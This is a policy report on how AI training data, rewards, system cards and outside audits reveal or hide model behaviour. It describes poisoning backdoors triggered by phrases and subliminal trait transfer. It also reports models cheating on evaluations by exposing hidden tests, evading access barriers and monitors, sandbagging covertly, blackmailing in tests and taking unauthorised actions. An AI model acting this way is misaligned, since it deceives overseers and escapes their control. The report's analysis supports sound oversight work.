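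The same data can also affect some answers much more than others. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that activity inside a model before fine-tuning helped to predict which questions it would answer badly afterwards. Even a perfect description of the fine-tuning data would not include that information.

### Traits in apparently unrelated data

The strongest evidence against relying on the data alone comes from experiments on what Cloud and colleagues called subliminal learning (*Nature*, 2026). For example, researchers instruct one model, the teacher, to love owls and then ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They remove any list that contains something other than numbers and fine-tune a second model, the student, on the rest. The student then becomes more likely to name the owl when asked for its favourite animal.

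van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, confirmed the effect independently, using 10,000 number lists for each trait. Their most striking result came from Qwen, an Alibaba model with 7 billion parameters. After training on lists from a teacher that loved Donald Trump, the student named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for a student trained on lists from an ordinary teacher. Chess moves also carried traits, though more weakly. But the effect was smaller in Google's Gemma and almost absent in Mistral's Ministral. For a few animals, including the elephant, training on the lists made Qwen less likely to name them.

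Reading the data would not have revealed the trait. The researchers trained a simple classifier to distinguish lists written by a teacher model with a trait from lists written by an ordinary teacher model, and its AUC was 0.53, barely better than guessing. More elaborate methods may do better. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) cites work that identified which part of an otherwise harmless dataset carried the trait.

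The most useful disclosure would be a record of how the developer made the data, including the instructions given to the teacher model. The teacher's name would also help. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that subliminal learning is most consistent when teacher and student derive from the same model. An EU summary should name the teacher if the teacher is on the market, so in this respect the summary could be more useful than the complete dataset. It would show where a trait might have come from, but not which trait to look for.

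It is unclear how much this matters for commercial models. Nature Asia reports that the original researchers considered the traits they tested simplistic and the mechanism unexplained. Van der Weijden and colleagues used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to that method. Part of the original evidence came from GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which the researchers fine-tuned through OpenAI's online service. OpenAI no longer offers the fine-tuning that the experiments used, and it does not disclose how the service trains models, which has made it harder to determine whether the effect depends on LoRA.

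### A few hundred documents

Even when harmful data is easy to recognise, there may be too little of it to find. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and mixed a small number of malicious documents into their pretraining data. One hundred of these documents were not enough to change the models' behaviour, but with 250, models of every size learned to produce gibberish whenever a prompt contained a particular phrase, and otherwise wrote normally. This happened even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

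For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. If the other documents averaged 1,000 tokens, an auditor who read 10,000 documents at random would have about a 1% chance of seeing any of the malicious ones. A summary or dataset list would mention only the web collection that contained them. Someone with full access could find them in minutes by searching for the phrase, but without knowing it would need software that looks for strange text.

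The constant number may not hold for behaviours that are harder to teach than producing gibberish, or for the most capable commercial models, which are much larger than 13 billion parameters. In a related experiment, a phrase made the model switch from English to German, but further training on clean text gradually weakened the effect. The constant number may also not hold for every kind of damage. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) measured how bad data worsens a model's predictions of ordinary text, and found that sensitivity depended on the model's size and on how far training had progressed. Still, the constant-number finding is a good reason not to judge a dataset's importance by its share of the total, as a percentage threshold for disclosure does.

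### Influence functions

In all these experiments, the researchers knew which data they had changed. An investigator usually starts with a model that has done something wrong and wants to know which documents were responsible. Researchers call this problem training-data attribution, and they define a document's influence as how the model's answer would have differed if the document had been left out of the training data.

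Retraining a model without a particular document would show how that document affected its behaviour, but would take a lot of computing. Each model in the *Alignment Pretraining* experiment took about 20,000 hours of computing on a specialised chip, so testing 100 documents one at a time would have taken about two million hours.

Influence functions, which machine-learning researchers borrowed from statistics, estimate the result without retraining. Suppose that training has found the parameters that give the lowest average loss over *n* documents. If one document, *z*, counted very slightly more or less, the best parameters would shift by a small amount that can be calculated. The method assumes that removing the document altogether would have an effect in proportion. The estimated change in the model's loss on an answer *a* is then

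Δ*L*(*a*) ≈ (1/*n*) ∇*L*(*a*)<sup>T</sup> *H*<sup>−1</sup> ∇*L*(*z*).

Here ∇*L*(*z*) is the gradient, a list of numbers, one for each parameter, showing how the loss on the document would change if that parameter changed slightly. ∇*L*(*a*) is the same for the answer. *H*, the Hessian, describes how the average loss curves as the parameters change together. In effect, the formula measures whether adjusting the parameters so that the model predicts the document better would also make the answer more probable. A positive result means the answer would have been less likely without the document.

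The Hessian has one entry for every pair of parameters, so for a model with 7 billion parameters it would have about 5 × 10<sup>19</sup> entries and fill roughly 100 million terabytes. Researchers therefore replace it with a much smaller approximation, compress the gradients, or follow the model's checkpoints through training, as *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) describes. They must still calculate a gradient for every document they consider, and doing that for the whole dataset takes about as much computation as one pass of training. Some researchers examine only a shortlist of likely documents, which helps only if the shortlist includes the responsible documents.

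Researchers can check the estimates by training many small models on random parts of the data and seeing whether the influence scores predict how the models' outputs differ. The results for language models have been disappointing. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) found that influence functions performed relatively poorly across several tasks, and suggested that earlier successes came more from the choice of examples than from accurate calculation. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites more recent studies in which the estimates only weakly matched the effects of removing data or giving it more weight.

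There are several likely reasons. The formula assumes that training has reached the lowest possible loss, which *Enhancing Training Data Attribution for Large Language Models with Fitting Error Consideration* (2024) describes as hard for language models to achieve. The assumption of proportional effects also fails when an investigator removes many documents, because the parameters change too much, as *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) explains. Finally, if 500 web pages repeat the same false claim, removing any one changes almost nothing, so each page may get a low score even though together they taught the model the claim.

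A high score can also be misleading. *Under the Influence* (2026), a controlled test of the method on pretraining data, warns that a document may score highly because it shares a feature with the answer other than the one being investigated. If a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose, for example, the top-ranked documents might be pages that give the correct dose of the same drug.

Using influence functions requires both the full training data and the model's parameters, so for most commercial models only the developer can use them. The method is useful for listing documents that may have influenced a model's behaviour, which researchers can then check by retraining a small model without those documents. It is not reliable enough to support a law requiring developers to name the documents behind a harmful answer, or a scheme that pays authors according to their influence on a model.

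### What rewards and tasks change

In reinforcement learning, the scoring rule can change the model's behaviour without adding any outside documents. The EU template has a place for ratings bought from human workers but not for a scoring rule that software applies, and California's twelve disclosure items all concern datasets.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a harmless example. After the company released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175%. When the word became even more common in later models, OpenAI's staff noticed that 66.7% of its uses were in answers written in an optional "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for only 2.5% of all answers. The company had trained this personality with a reward for playful language. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, the reward gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins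 than to other answers to the same problem.

OpenAI had applied the reward only to the Nerdy personality, but the habit spread to ordinary answers, probably partly because the company reused the model's answers as examples for later training. Someone with full access to the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 would have found many mentions of goblins, as OpenAI did, but not the reward that had produced them. OpenAI had all the records and still did not know what it was rewarding until it investigated. By then it had started training GPT-5.5.

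A model trained on another model's scores can also pick up traits from it that have nothing to do with the task. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Kim and Choi had models write invented syllables or numbers, which a second model, the judge, scored. They gave the judge a favourite animal, whose name never appeared in what the trained model saw. In 17 of 48 versions of the experiment, the trained model's preference moved towards that animal by a statistically reliable amount. The shifts were tiny, typically changing the relative probability of two animals' names by about 7%. In several of the 17 cases, the animal the model named when asked did not measurably change. The models had fewer than 2 billion parameters, and the researchers detected no transfer when the judge belonged to a different model family. But judges that favoured rude, harsh or persuasive answers also passed on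 some of those tendencies, which matter more than a preference for an animal.

Disclosing the training data could not have revealed this, because the trained model learned only from text it had written itself. A reader would have needed to know which model acted as judge and how that judge had been instructed or trained.

The wording of the examples also affects behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues first trained Claude on about 10,000 conversations in which the assistant resisted a temptation to behave badly. This lowered its rate of misaligned behaviour in tests from 22% to 15%. When they rewrote the answers so that the assistant more often explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, even though a summary would describe both datasets in the same words.

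A useful disclosure about post-training would list each group of tasks, what earned a reward, whether people, software or another model gave the score, and whether the developer reused the answers in later training. For the Nerdy personality, it would have mentioned the reward for playful language but not the goblins, because OpenAI didn't know about them. Developers should therefore keep a sample of the scored answers, so that they or a regulator can look for the cause when a strange habit appears. Developers could share the exact tasks and scoring rules only with a regulator or auditor, as with the results of filtering experiments.

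It is harder for a developer to justify keeping secret whether it trained a model on situations that resemble its safety tests. Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the model's blackmail rate in the tests fell almost to zero. In situations unlike those in its training, however, the model still misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. A customer who reads a near-zero score needs to know that the model was trained on similar situations, and the developer can say so in one sentence without revealing any of its methods.

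## Reporting what a model can do and how it behaves

Training data is a poor guide to what a finished model will do, so a hospital or a regulator has to rely mainly on tests of the model itself. Developers run most of these tests before anyone else can use the model. California and the European Union require the developers of the largest models to report some of the results, and New York will do the same from January 2027.

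### What developers must publish or file

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, applies to "frontier developers", meaning those that train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. These developers must publish a transparency report on their website by the time they release a new or substantially modified model. The minimum report contains very little about behaviour. It gives the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, the intended uses, any general restrictions on use, and a way to contact the company.

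A developer whose annual revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeds $500 million must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part. *California SB 53* (2025) defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to a disaster. The disaster must be a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. It must also involve help with weapons of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes its developer's or user's control. A chatbot that often tells patients the wrong dose falls outside this definition, so SB 53 does not require its developer to report how often that happens.

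Developers can meet the requirement by putting the information in a system card, and the large companies already published system cards. The law does not specify which tests to run or how to describe them, but it forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025), the attorney general enforces the law through civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

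Large developers must also publish a safety framework that sets out how they assess and manage these risks, and update it every year. According to another law firm, ZwillGen (2025), they must also report catastrophic-risk assessments to the state. These reports cover the company's internal use of its own models and are not public.

The EU's Code of Practice gives developers two documents to complete. One, the Model Documentation Form, covers a general-purpose model's size, architecture, training process, data, computing and energy use, but includes almost nothing about how the model behaves. Developers must keep the form for ten years. They give part of it to companies that build on the model and the rest to the authorities on request, and they don't have to publish any of it. Most open-source models are exempt.

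The Safety and Security Model Report contains far more about behaviour. It covers only models with "systemic risk", which the AI Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The developer describes what the model can do, how it tends to act and how the developer intends it to act, and explains why the remaining risk is acceptable. The developer also supplies the test results, with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each test. A reader can learn more from random samples than from examples the developer picked. But the full report goes to the AI Office. Developers need to publish only a summary, and only if that would help to assess or reduce systemic risk.

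New York's RAISE Act, as amended, closely follows California's SB 53 and uses the same thresholds for computing and revenue. A company that already publishes a report under SB 53 should need to make few changes, though it must also register with New York.

| Requirement | Who it covers | What the public sees | What only authorities or customers see |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Models above 10<sup>26</sup> operations; fuller duties for developers above $500 million in revenue | Transparency report; large developers' safety frameworks | Risk assessments of internal use |
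| EU Model Documentation Form | Signatories with general-purpose models, except most open-source ones | Nothing required | The form: part for companies that build on the model, the rest for authorities on request |
| EU Model Report | Signatories with models of systemic risk | A summary, where needed | The full report |
| RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Much the same as SB 53 | Much the same as SB 53 | Registration and risk filings |

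Most models are too small for the rules on severe risks to apply to them. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token. The larger Olmo 3 model has 32 billion parameters and was trained on 5.9 trillion tokens, so its training took about 1.1 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. That is roughly a ninth of the European threshold and a ninetieth of the Californian one.

Developers of open-weight models decide for themselves what to report. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face. All but two had a model card, and 75.2% of the models had some information about safety. Often this was a general warning that the model "may generate harmful content", with no description of the test behind it or the conditions in which the model failed.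 More popular models were no better documented. Users can test an open-weight model themselves, but a small company may not have the staff to do so.

### What a reader needs to know about a test

A score means little unless the reader knows how the developer produced it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September with the company's most capable released model at the time, shows how much these details matter.

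The report should identify the exact version tested, because one model can be sold in several forms. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two products built on the same model. Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards that block certain biology and cybersecurity tasks. A biology score for Mythos may therefore greatly overstate the help an ordinary Fable user could get with biology tasks.

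The wording of the instructions can also change the result. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Astra simulated hacking exercises in which internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, the model attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. When the instructions more clearly ruled it out, the model did so in two of 500. Publishing only the second figure would be accurate, but it could understate the risk for customers, who often write vague instructions.

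Which of two models scores higher can depend on effort, meaning how much text or time a model can use before it answers. OpenAI tested two cheaper models on ExploitGym, a set of 869 challenges in which the model has to turn a known software flaw into a working attack. The older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 30.3% and the newer GPT-6 Sol 22.1%. But GPT-5.6 Sol used far more tokens, and at similar token counts GPT-6 Sol did better.

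A reader also needs the number of tasks and attempts. In another test, Astra broke into 10 of 22 software targets, which OpenAI reports as 45.5%. That figure looks more precise than a test on 22 targets can be. If the 22 were a random sample of similar targets, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 27% to 65%.

On a test of reverse engineering (working out how a program works without its source code), Astra solved 99.2% of the challenges in at least one of four attempts. A model with a 70% chance of solving each challenge on any one attempt would score the same, because 1 − 0.3<sup>4</sup> is about 0.992. Best-of-four scoring makes sense for an attacker who can keep trying, but it would mislead a customer who will use the first answer. OpenAI also reports single-attempt results.

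A human baseline helps readers interpret a model's score, but its value depends on who the humans were and how many took part. OpenAI had 12 scientists with PhDs take a test on troubleshooting unpublished laboratory procedures and used the 80th percentile of their scores, 36.4%, as its threshold. Only two or three people in a group of 12 score above the 80th percentile, so a different group could have produced a noticeably different threshold.

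### One model with three time horizons

The scoring rule can matter more than any of these details, as the non-profit METR (2026) found when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR summarises a model's ability on software tasks as its 50% time horizon. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is how long a person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time, not how long the model can keep working.

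To estimate it, METR gives the model tasks of many different lengths and fits a curve to its successes and failures. The curve can be written as

*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>*β*</sup>),

where *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, *h* is the time horizon, and *β* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half.

Small changes in how long tasks are scored can greatly change the time horizon *h*. Suppose *β* is 0.7 and a model completes 55% of eight-hour tasks, which gives a horizon of about 11 hours. If a more generous scoring rule raises that 55% to 90% for the same work, the horizon becomes about 185 hours.

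The choice of rule became unavoidable with GPT-5.6 Sol because METR detected more cheating by it than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. Cheating here means exploiting a bug in the test or using a method the task forbids. In one case, the model put code in its practice submissions to reveal the hidden tests METR would use to mark its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

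| How METR counted cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval | What a reader given only this figure might conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | The model can handle about a day and a half of skilled work |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | It can handle nearly two weeks' work |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None given | It can handle nearly seven weeks' work |

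A manager might assign the model anything from a bug fix to a whole project, depending on whether they saw only the lowest figure or only the highest. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. At 270 hours, it would seem to be far ahead of both.

METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating removed all the data from several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval around the 71-hour figure extends to about five and a half years of full-time work. The 270-hour figure is well beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. The lowest figure is the best guide for someone who wants honest work done, since they have no use for a program written to fool the tests. But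 it may understate what the model could do if it tried to solve the tasks properly. Finding a way to cheat is also a sign of ability that matters to someone worried about cyberattacks.

METR instead based its conclusion on other test scores that OpenAI shared and on the general trend in AI. It judged that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art and could not fully automate AI research. That seems reasonable, but it is harder for outsiders to check than a score. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the text. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked any that relied on private information.

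### Reading OpenAI's and Anthropic's system cards

Refusals cause a similar scoring problem in Astra's biology results. OpenAI uses four tests to decide whether a model has High capability, meaning that it could give a novice meaningful help with a known biological threat. Astra sometimes declined to answer, and OpenAI reports the scores both with refusals counted as wrong and with refusals counted as right.

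| Test | Questions | OpenAI's threshold | Refusals counted as wrong | Refusals counted as right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology problems | 322 | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| Published laboratory procedures | 108 | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Knowledge gained from practical experience | 60 | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| Unpublished laboratory procedures | 156 | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

The test of practical knowledge is the only one where counting refusals and incomplete answers as correct changes whether Astra passes the threshold. Astra answered 38 of the 60 questions correctly, and counting the 16 refusals and incomplete answers as correct raises the score to 54. Leaving those 16 out would give 38 out of 44, or 86%. OpenAI used the higher score and treated Astra as having High capability. This is the cautious choice for a safety decision, because a user who got past the refusals might obtain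 the answers. The higher score is less suitable as an estimate of what the model knows, since Astra would probably have got some of the 16 wrong.

A better solution is to test a version of the model that hasn't been trained to refuse. OpenAI did this for several tests of Critical capability, its next level up, which includes helping an expert develop a new kind of threat. Astra stayed below the threshold on all four of OpenAI's current tests for that level. The company says setting those thresholds was difficult. For three of them, it drew on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts.

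Companies can also change a threshold between models. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, a review of an Anthropic system card, the blogger Zvi complains that the company narrowed its definition of dangerous help with new biological and chemical weapons. The old definition covered a model that could significantly help attackers in general. The new one covers only a model that could stand in for scarce, world-class experts, which is a higher bar. Anthropic calls this a revision in its safety policy but a clarification in its system card. The new definition may be a better measure of danger, as Anthropic argues, though Zvi rejects its reasoning. Either way, someone comparing cards from before and after the change needs to know that "below the threshold" means something different in each.

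Astra's cybersecurity results show how a launch page can leave out a caveat that appears in the system card. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, advertises a score of 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known browser flaws into attacks. In the system card, OpenAI warns that this score may be inflated because Astra may have learned about the flaws in training. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different known flaw and used that instead.

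OpenAI therefore built a second version of the test from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended, and the model's best success rate was 31.5%. The gap between the two scores doesn't measure how much Astra had memorised, because the new flaws may be harder to exploit, and the original test combines five attempts and gives partial credit for progress. The lower score is still a better guide to how the model would handle flaws it has never seen. In this second test, Astra also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported before.

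Anthropic sometimes reports a model's risk by comparing it with an earlier model. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, states that Opus 5 is not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5 and shows no new worrying traits. Anthropic had already judged that Fable 5 posed very low alignment risk, meaning risk from the model's own misbehaviour. This approach avoids repetition, but any mistake in the Fable 5 assessment would carry over to Opus 5, and readers have to find the Fable 5 card to see the evidence.

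### Which claims outsiders can check

Readers can check some of the arithmetic in a system card. Astra scored 68.2 on HealthBench Professional, a test of answers to clinicians' questions, before OpenAI adjusted for length. The company deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, and Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters. The deduction is therefore about 3.5 points, which gives the published score of 64.7.

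Outsiders can also repeat a test if the questions are public and the model is available to customers. They may not get the same result, because OpenAI ran many of its safety tests without the additional safeguards that customers encounter. An independent group with special access can help. SecureBio, a non-profit that supplied the virology questions, tested a pre-release version of Astra and reported a score of 57.8% after excluding refusals. That falls between OpenAI's two scores for the same kind of problem, so gross error or exaggeration by OpenAI is unlikely.

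Readers have to take the developer's word for other claims. To predict how Astra would behave at work, OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to its coding assistant. Its monitoring software flagged seriously misaligned behaviour in 34 tasks for Astra and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI describes the method in detail and gives four examples of what went wrong, including one in which Astra extracted a secret access key and used it to read messages. But nobody outside the company can rerun the tasks or check whether the software missed other cases. Readers also have to trust OpenAI's statement that Astra was trained on "diverse datasets", which is the system card's only real description of the training data.

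Developers can make mistakes when reporting facts that only they can check. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 originally stated that the company had trained only on the public training questions from ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. Anthropic later corrected this, because it had also trained on the public test questions. The reported score was unaffected because it came from a separate set of questions that Anthropic had not used for training, but no reader could have found the mistake by using the model. OpenAI also revised Astra's health scores 19 days after release because it had configured the test wrongly. Both companies recorded the corrections in a public change log, which is good practice. Because reports can change in this way, a customer should note the date of the version she relied on.

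Samples of a model's work would let readers find some errors themselves. OpenAI decided to retire one biology test after reading records of how its models had approached it. Each question had one correct answer out of five, but the test was supposed to hide from the models how many were correct. Some unfinished versions of the model inferred this from a setting whose name contained "single_true". A table of scores would not reveal such a flaw. The five random samples that the EU's Model Report requires might reveal it, but they could easily miss something that happens in one run out of 50.

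OpenAI keeps a fuller internal report on its safeguards, which its leaders used when deciding that Astra was safe to release. The company says this report contains information that could help attackers. It also withholds its detailed scenarios for biological attacks but has shown them to selected outsiders. The risk of helping attackers is a good reason to leave out details of how someone might defeat a safeguard, but not to leave out the number of runs in a test, the instructions given to the model for harmless tasks, or whether an outside group has repeated the result. A drafter could require developers to state those facts beside every score.

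### What a published behaviour specification promises

A test of behaviour also needs a standard of good behaviour. Several developers publish one, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, Anthropic's constitution for Claude, and the charter for Apertus. These documents describe the principles a model should follow, which instructions take priority when they conflict, and what the model should refuse to do. OpenAI trains its models on varied examples of how the principles apply, and bases stricter rules for users under 18 on the Model Spec.

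The main benefit of a specification for outsiders is that they can tell a model's faults from its developer's decisions. If a chatbot refuses to discuss a medicine with a teenager, a parent can find out whether the developer intended that and, if so, object to the policy. Without a specification, the developer could call any embarrassing answer a mistake. SB 53 does not require one, but the EU's Model Report does, so the AI Office can compare what the developer intended with the test results.

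A specification describes how a developer wants a model to behave, but does not guarantee that the model will comply. For example, OpenAI intends its models to respect warnings and access restrictions instead of looking for ways around them. In a test using workplace tasks with such barriers, Astra looked for a way around them in 19% of runs, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 64%. OpenAI designed the test after it had finished training Astra, so Astra probably didn't do better because it had practised for the test. Most of the situations were low-stakes, and OpenAI ran the test without its usual additional safeguards. Even so, readers could not have learned from the rule alone that the older model broke it in most runs.

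OpenAI gives Astra a confirmation policy for when to ask the user for approval, such as before a purchase. In deliberately difficult tests, the model still made unauthorised transactions in 4.3% of runs with the policy, compared with 6.8% without it. A company that plans to let the model spend money needs those figures as well as the policy. A developer could make its specification much more useful by publishing, for each important rule, how often the model broke it and in what kind of test.

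A specification also leaves out habits that the developer never intended, such as ChatGPT's tendency to mention goblins. Developers revise specifications, so readers need dated versions and a statement of which version applies to each model.

### When a model recognises a test

Even a carefully reported test covers only a small sample of what people will ask a model to do. In one of OpenAI's tests, an agent built on Astra received misleading notifications that encouraged it to act improperly, and it did so in none of 151 tasks. An agent with a true failure rate of 2% would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 151. The larger replay of 54,218 employees' tasks could also miss rare behaviour. A behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 tasks would have only about a 42% chance of appearing in the replay, but it would occur about 100 times a day in a service that handles ten million tasks daily.

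More tests help detect rare behaviour, but not if the model behaves differently when tested. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and some models' reasoning mentions that they may be in a test. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found this in 50.6% of its Astra samples when the model used its highest reasoning effort. A good result may then apply only to situations the model treats as tests.

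A model that recognises a test may still behave as it would have otherwise. In one of Apollo's tests, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs. But Apollo, which had three days for its work, concluded that such low rates were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction.

OpenAI gives two main replies. It designed several tests after it had finished training Astra, so the model could not have trained on them. It also replays real tasks, which look more like ordinary work. When it left out every replayed task in which either model's reasoning mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol. The second reply is stronger because it suggests that recognising tests does not explain the improvement. But it depends on the models writing down when they recognise a test, and OpenAI reports that Astra often writes less of its reasoning than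 the older model and can more easily control what it writes.

Ability scores are open to the same doubt, since a model could deliberately do badly. OpenAI instructed Astra to get questions about dangerous subjects wrong and to hide that it was doing so. A second model read Astra's reasoning to look for deliberate errors and caught fewer than 11% of them, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried this covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". Because OpenAI had told Astra to deceive, the experiment shows that Astra can hide its ability, not that it does so unprompted. The result still weakens any claim that a low score on a dangerous subject proves a lack of knowledge.

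OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a one-page summary of the system card, lists the decline in the company's ability to monitor Astra among the most important facts about the launch. OpenAI deserves credit for that, since it could easily have left the finding deep in a long document. It responds that the evidence comes largely from experiments in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol in its alignment tests. But a model might recognise some of those tests, so they can't fully answer the worry. OpenAI also monitors the model's use of tools after release, which could reveal behaviour that the tests missed.

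METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's obvious faults somewhat reassuring. If OpenAI could detect the model cheating and concealing its misbehaviour, METR reasoned, it would probably also detect something worse. But a later model with far fewer visible faults could be either better behaved or better at avoiding detection. METR thinks evaluators cannot tell which from tests before release, because they would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

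## Outside checks and incident reports

Several kinds of people can check a developer's claims about its model's behaviour, but few outsiders get the deep access that METR thinks evaluators need. Those with the most access often face the tightest limits on discussing what they see.

| Who checks | What they can usually see | Ties to the developer | What they can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government institute, such as the UK's AISI | Models before release, sometimes without safeguards | No financial ties, but it needs the developer's cooperation | Its own reports, within any terms it accepted in return for access |
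| Contracted evaluator, such as SecureBio | One model or set of tests, for a limited time | The developer chooses it | Often only what the developer approves |
| Embedded evaluator, such as METR at Anthropic | Internal tools, documents and staff | The developer lets it in and could end the arrangement | Its own findings, with limited redactions |
| Auditor under Illinois law | Evidence of whether the developer followed the law and its own safety rules | The developer hires it, but it may have no financial interest in the developer | A summary and a redacted report |
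| Independent researcher | The released model | None | Anything, within the product's terms of use |
| Whistleblower | Whatever her job lets her see | The developer employs her | Very little, since the law mainly protects reports to authorities and managers |

AISI has no power over developers, but it publishes awkward results. Wright (2026), in the law firm digest *AI Round-Up*, describes AISI's report on cybersecurity tests it ran from 25 to 28 July. Agents took 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, including an attempt to get malicious code into a real software project. AISI's security team contained the activity within about an hour. The institute published its report a week after the tests ended, although the episode was embarrassing for both AISI and Anthropic.

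The public learns less from the American government's testing. Under an executive order of 2 June, developers can volunteer a model for review up to 30 days before release. The White House has kept the testing criteria private, so buyers of a reviewed model can't tell what the reviewers looked for. The EU's AI Office has more power than either government's testers, since it can demand documents, commission independent evaluations and impose fines.

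Whistleblowers may know about problems that no outsider would think to ask about. California's SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against employees who report a serious danger from catastrophic risk or a breach of the act, but it covers only those whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed that an agent had copied files from a government website might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Illinois's new law, SB 315, also protects employees who report violations in good faith and requires an internal reporting process, according to LegiScan's summary, *IL SB0315*.

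### Audits and embedded evaluators

SB 315 is also the first American law to require outside audits of large AI developers, as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the annual audits begin a year later. It uses the same computing and revenue thresholds as SB 53.

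The auditor must have expertise in the safety of the most advanced models and judge whether the developer has substantially complied with the Illinois act, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* adds that the auditor's pay may not depend on the result. A summary and a redacted report must be published within 30 days, and the state's emergency-management agency and attorney general also receive the findings. Carahsoft, a software vendor, says the maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation of the act and $3 million for each later one.

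Much of an audit will compare what the developer did with the safety framework it wrote for itself, so a company that promises little can pass easily. The audit could still catch a company that announced a test and never ran it, which a reader of the system card could not do. The choice of auditor is a bigger weakness, because an auditor who hopes to be hired again next year has a reason to be lenient even if the fee is fixed.

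Two California bills introduced in 2025 dealt with AI auditors. AB 1405 proposed a public register of auditors and a way to report misconduct by those on it. SB 813 proposed that the state approve private bodies to certify developers that volunteered for checks. In the bill's early versions, certification gave developers some protection from lawsuits over harm caused by their models. This protection would give developers a strong reason to take part, but also a reason to choose the most lenient certifier. It would also make it harder for an injured person to win a case, because of a certificate she had no say in. Unlike Illinois law, neither bill required developers to undergo an audit.

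The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a one-page voluntary agreement that President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Each company promises to hire an independent auditor or evaluator, whose reports go to an independent committee of its board. But according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the companies did not agree on a common auditor or testing method. A company could therefore arguably keep its promise by hiring an undemanding auditor. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that Trump described the approach as "self-policing".

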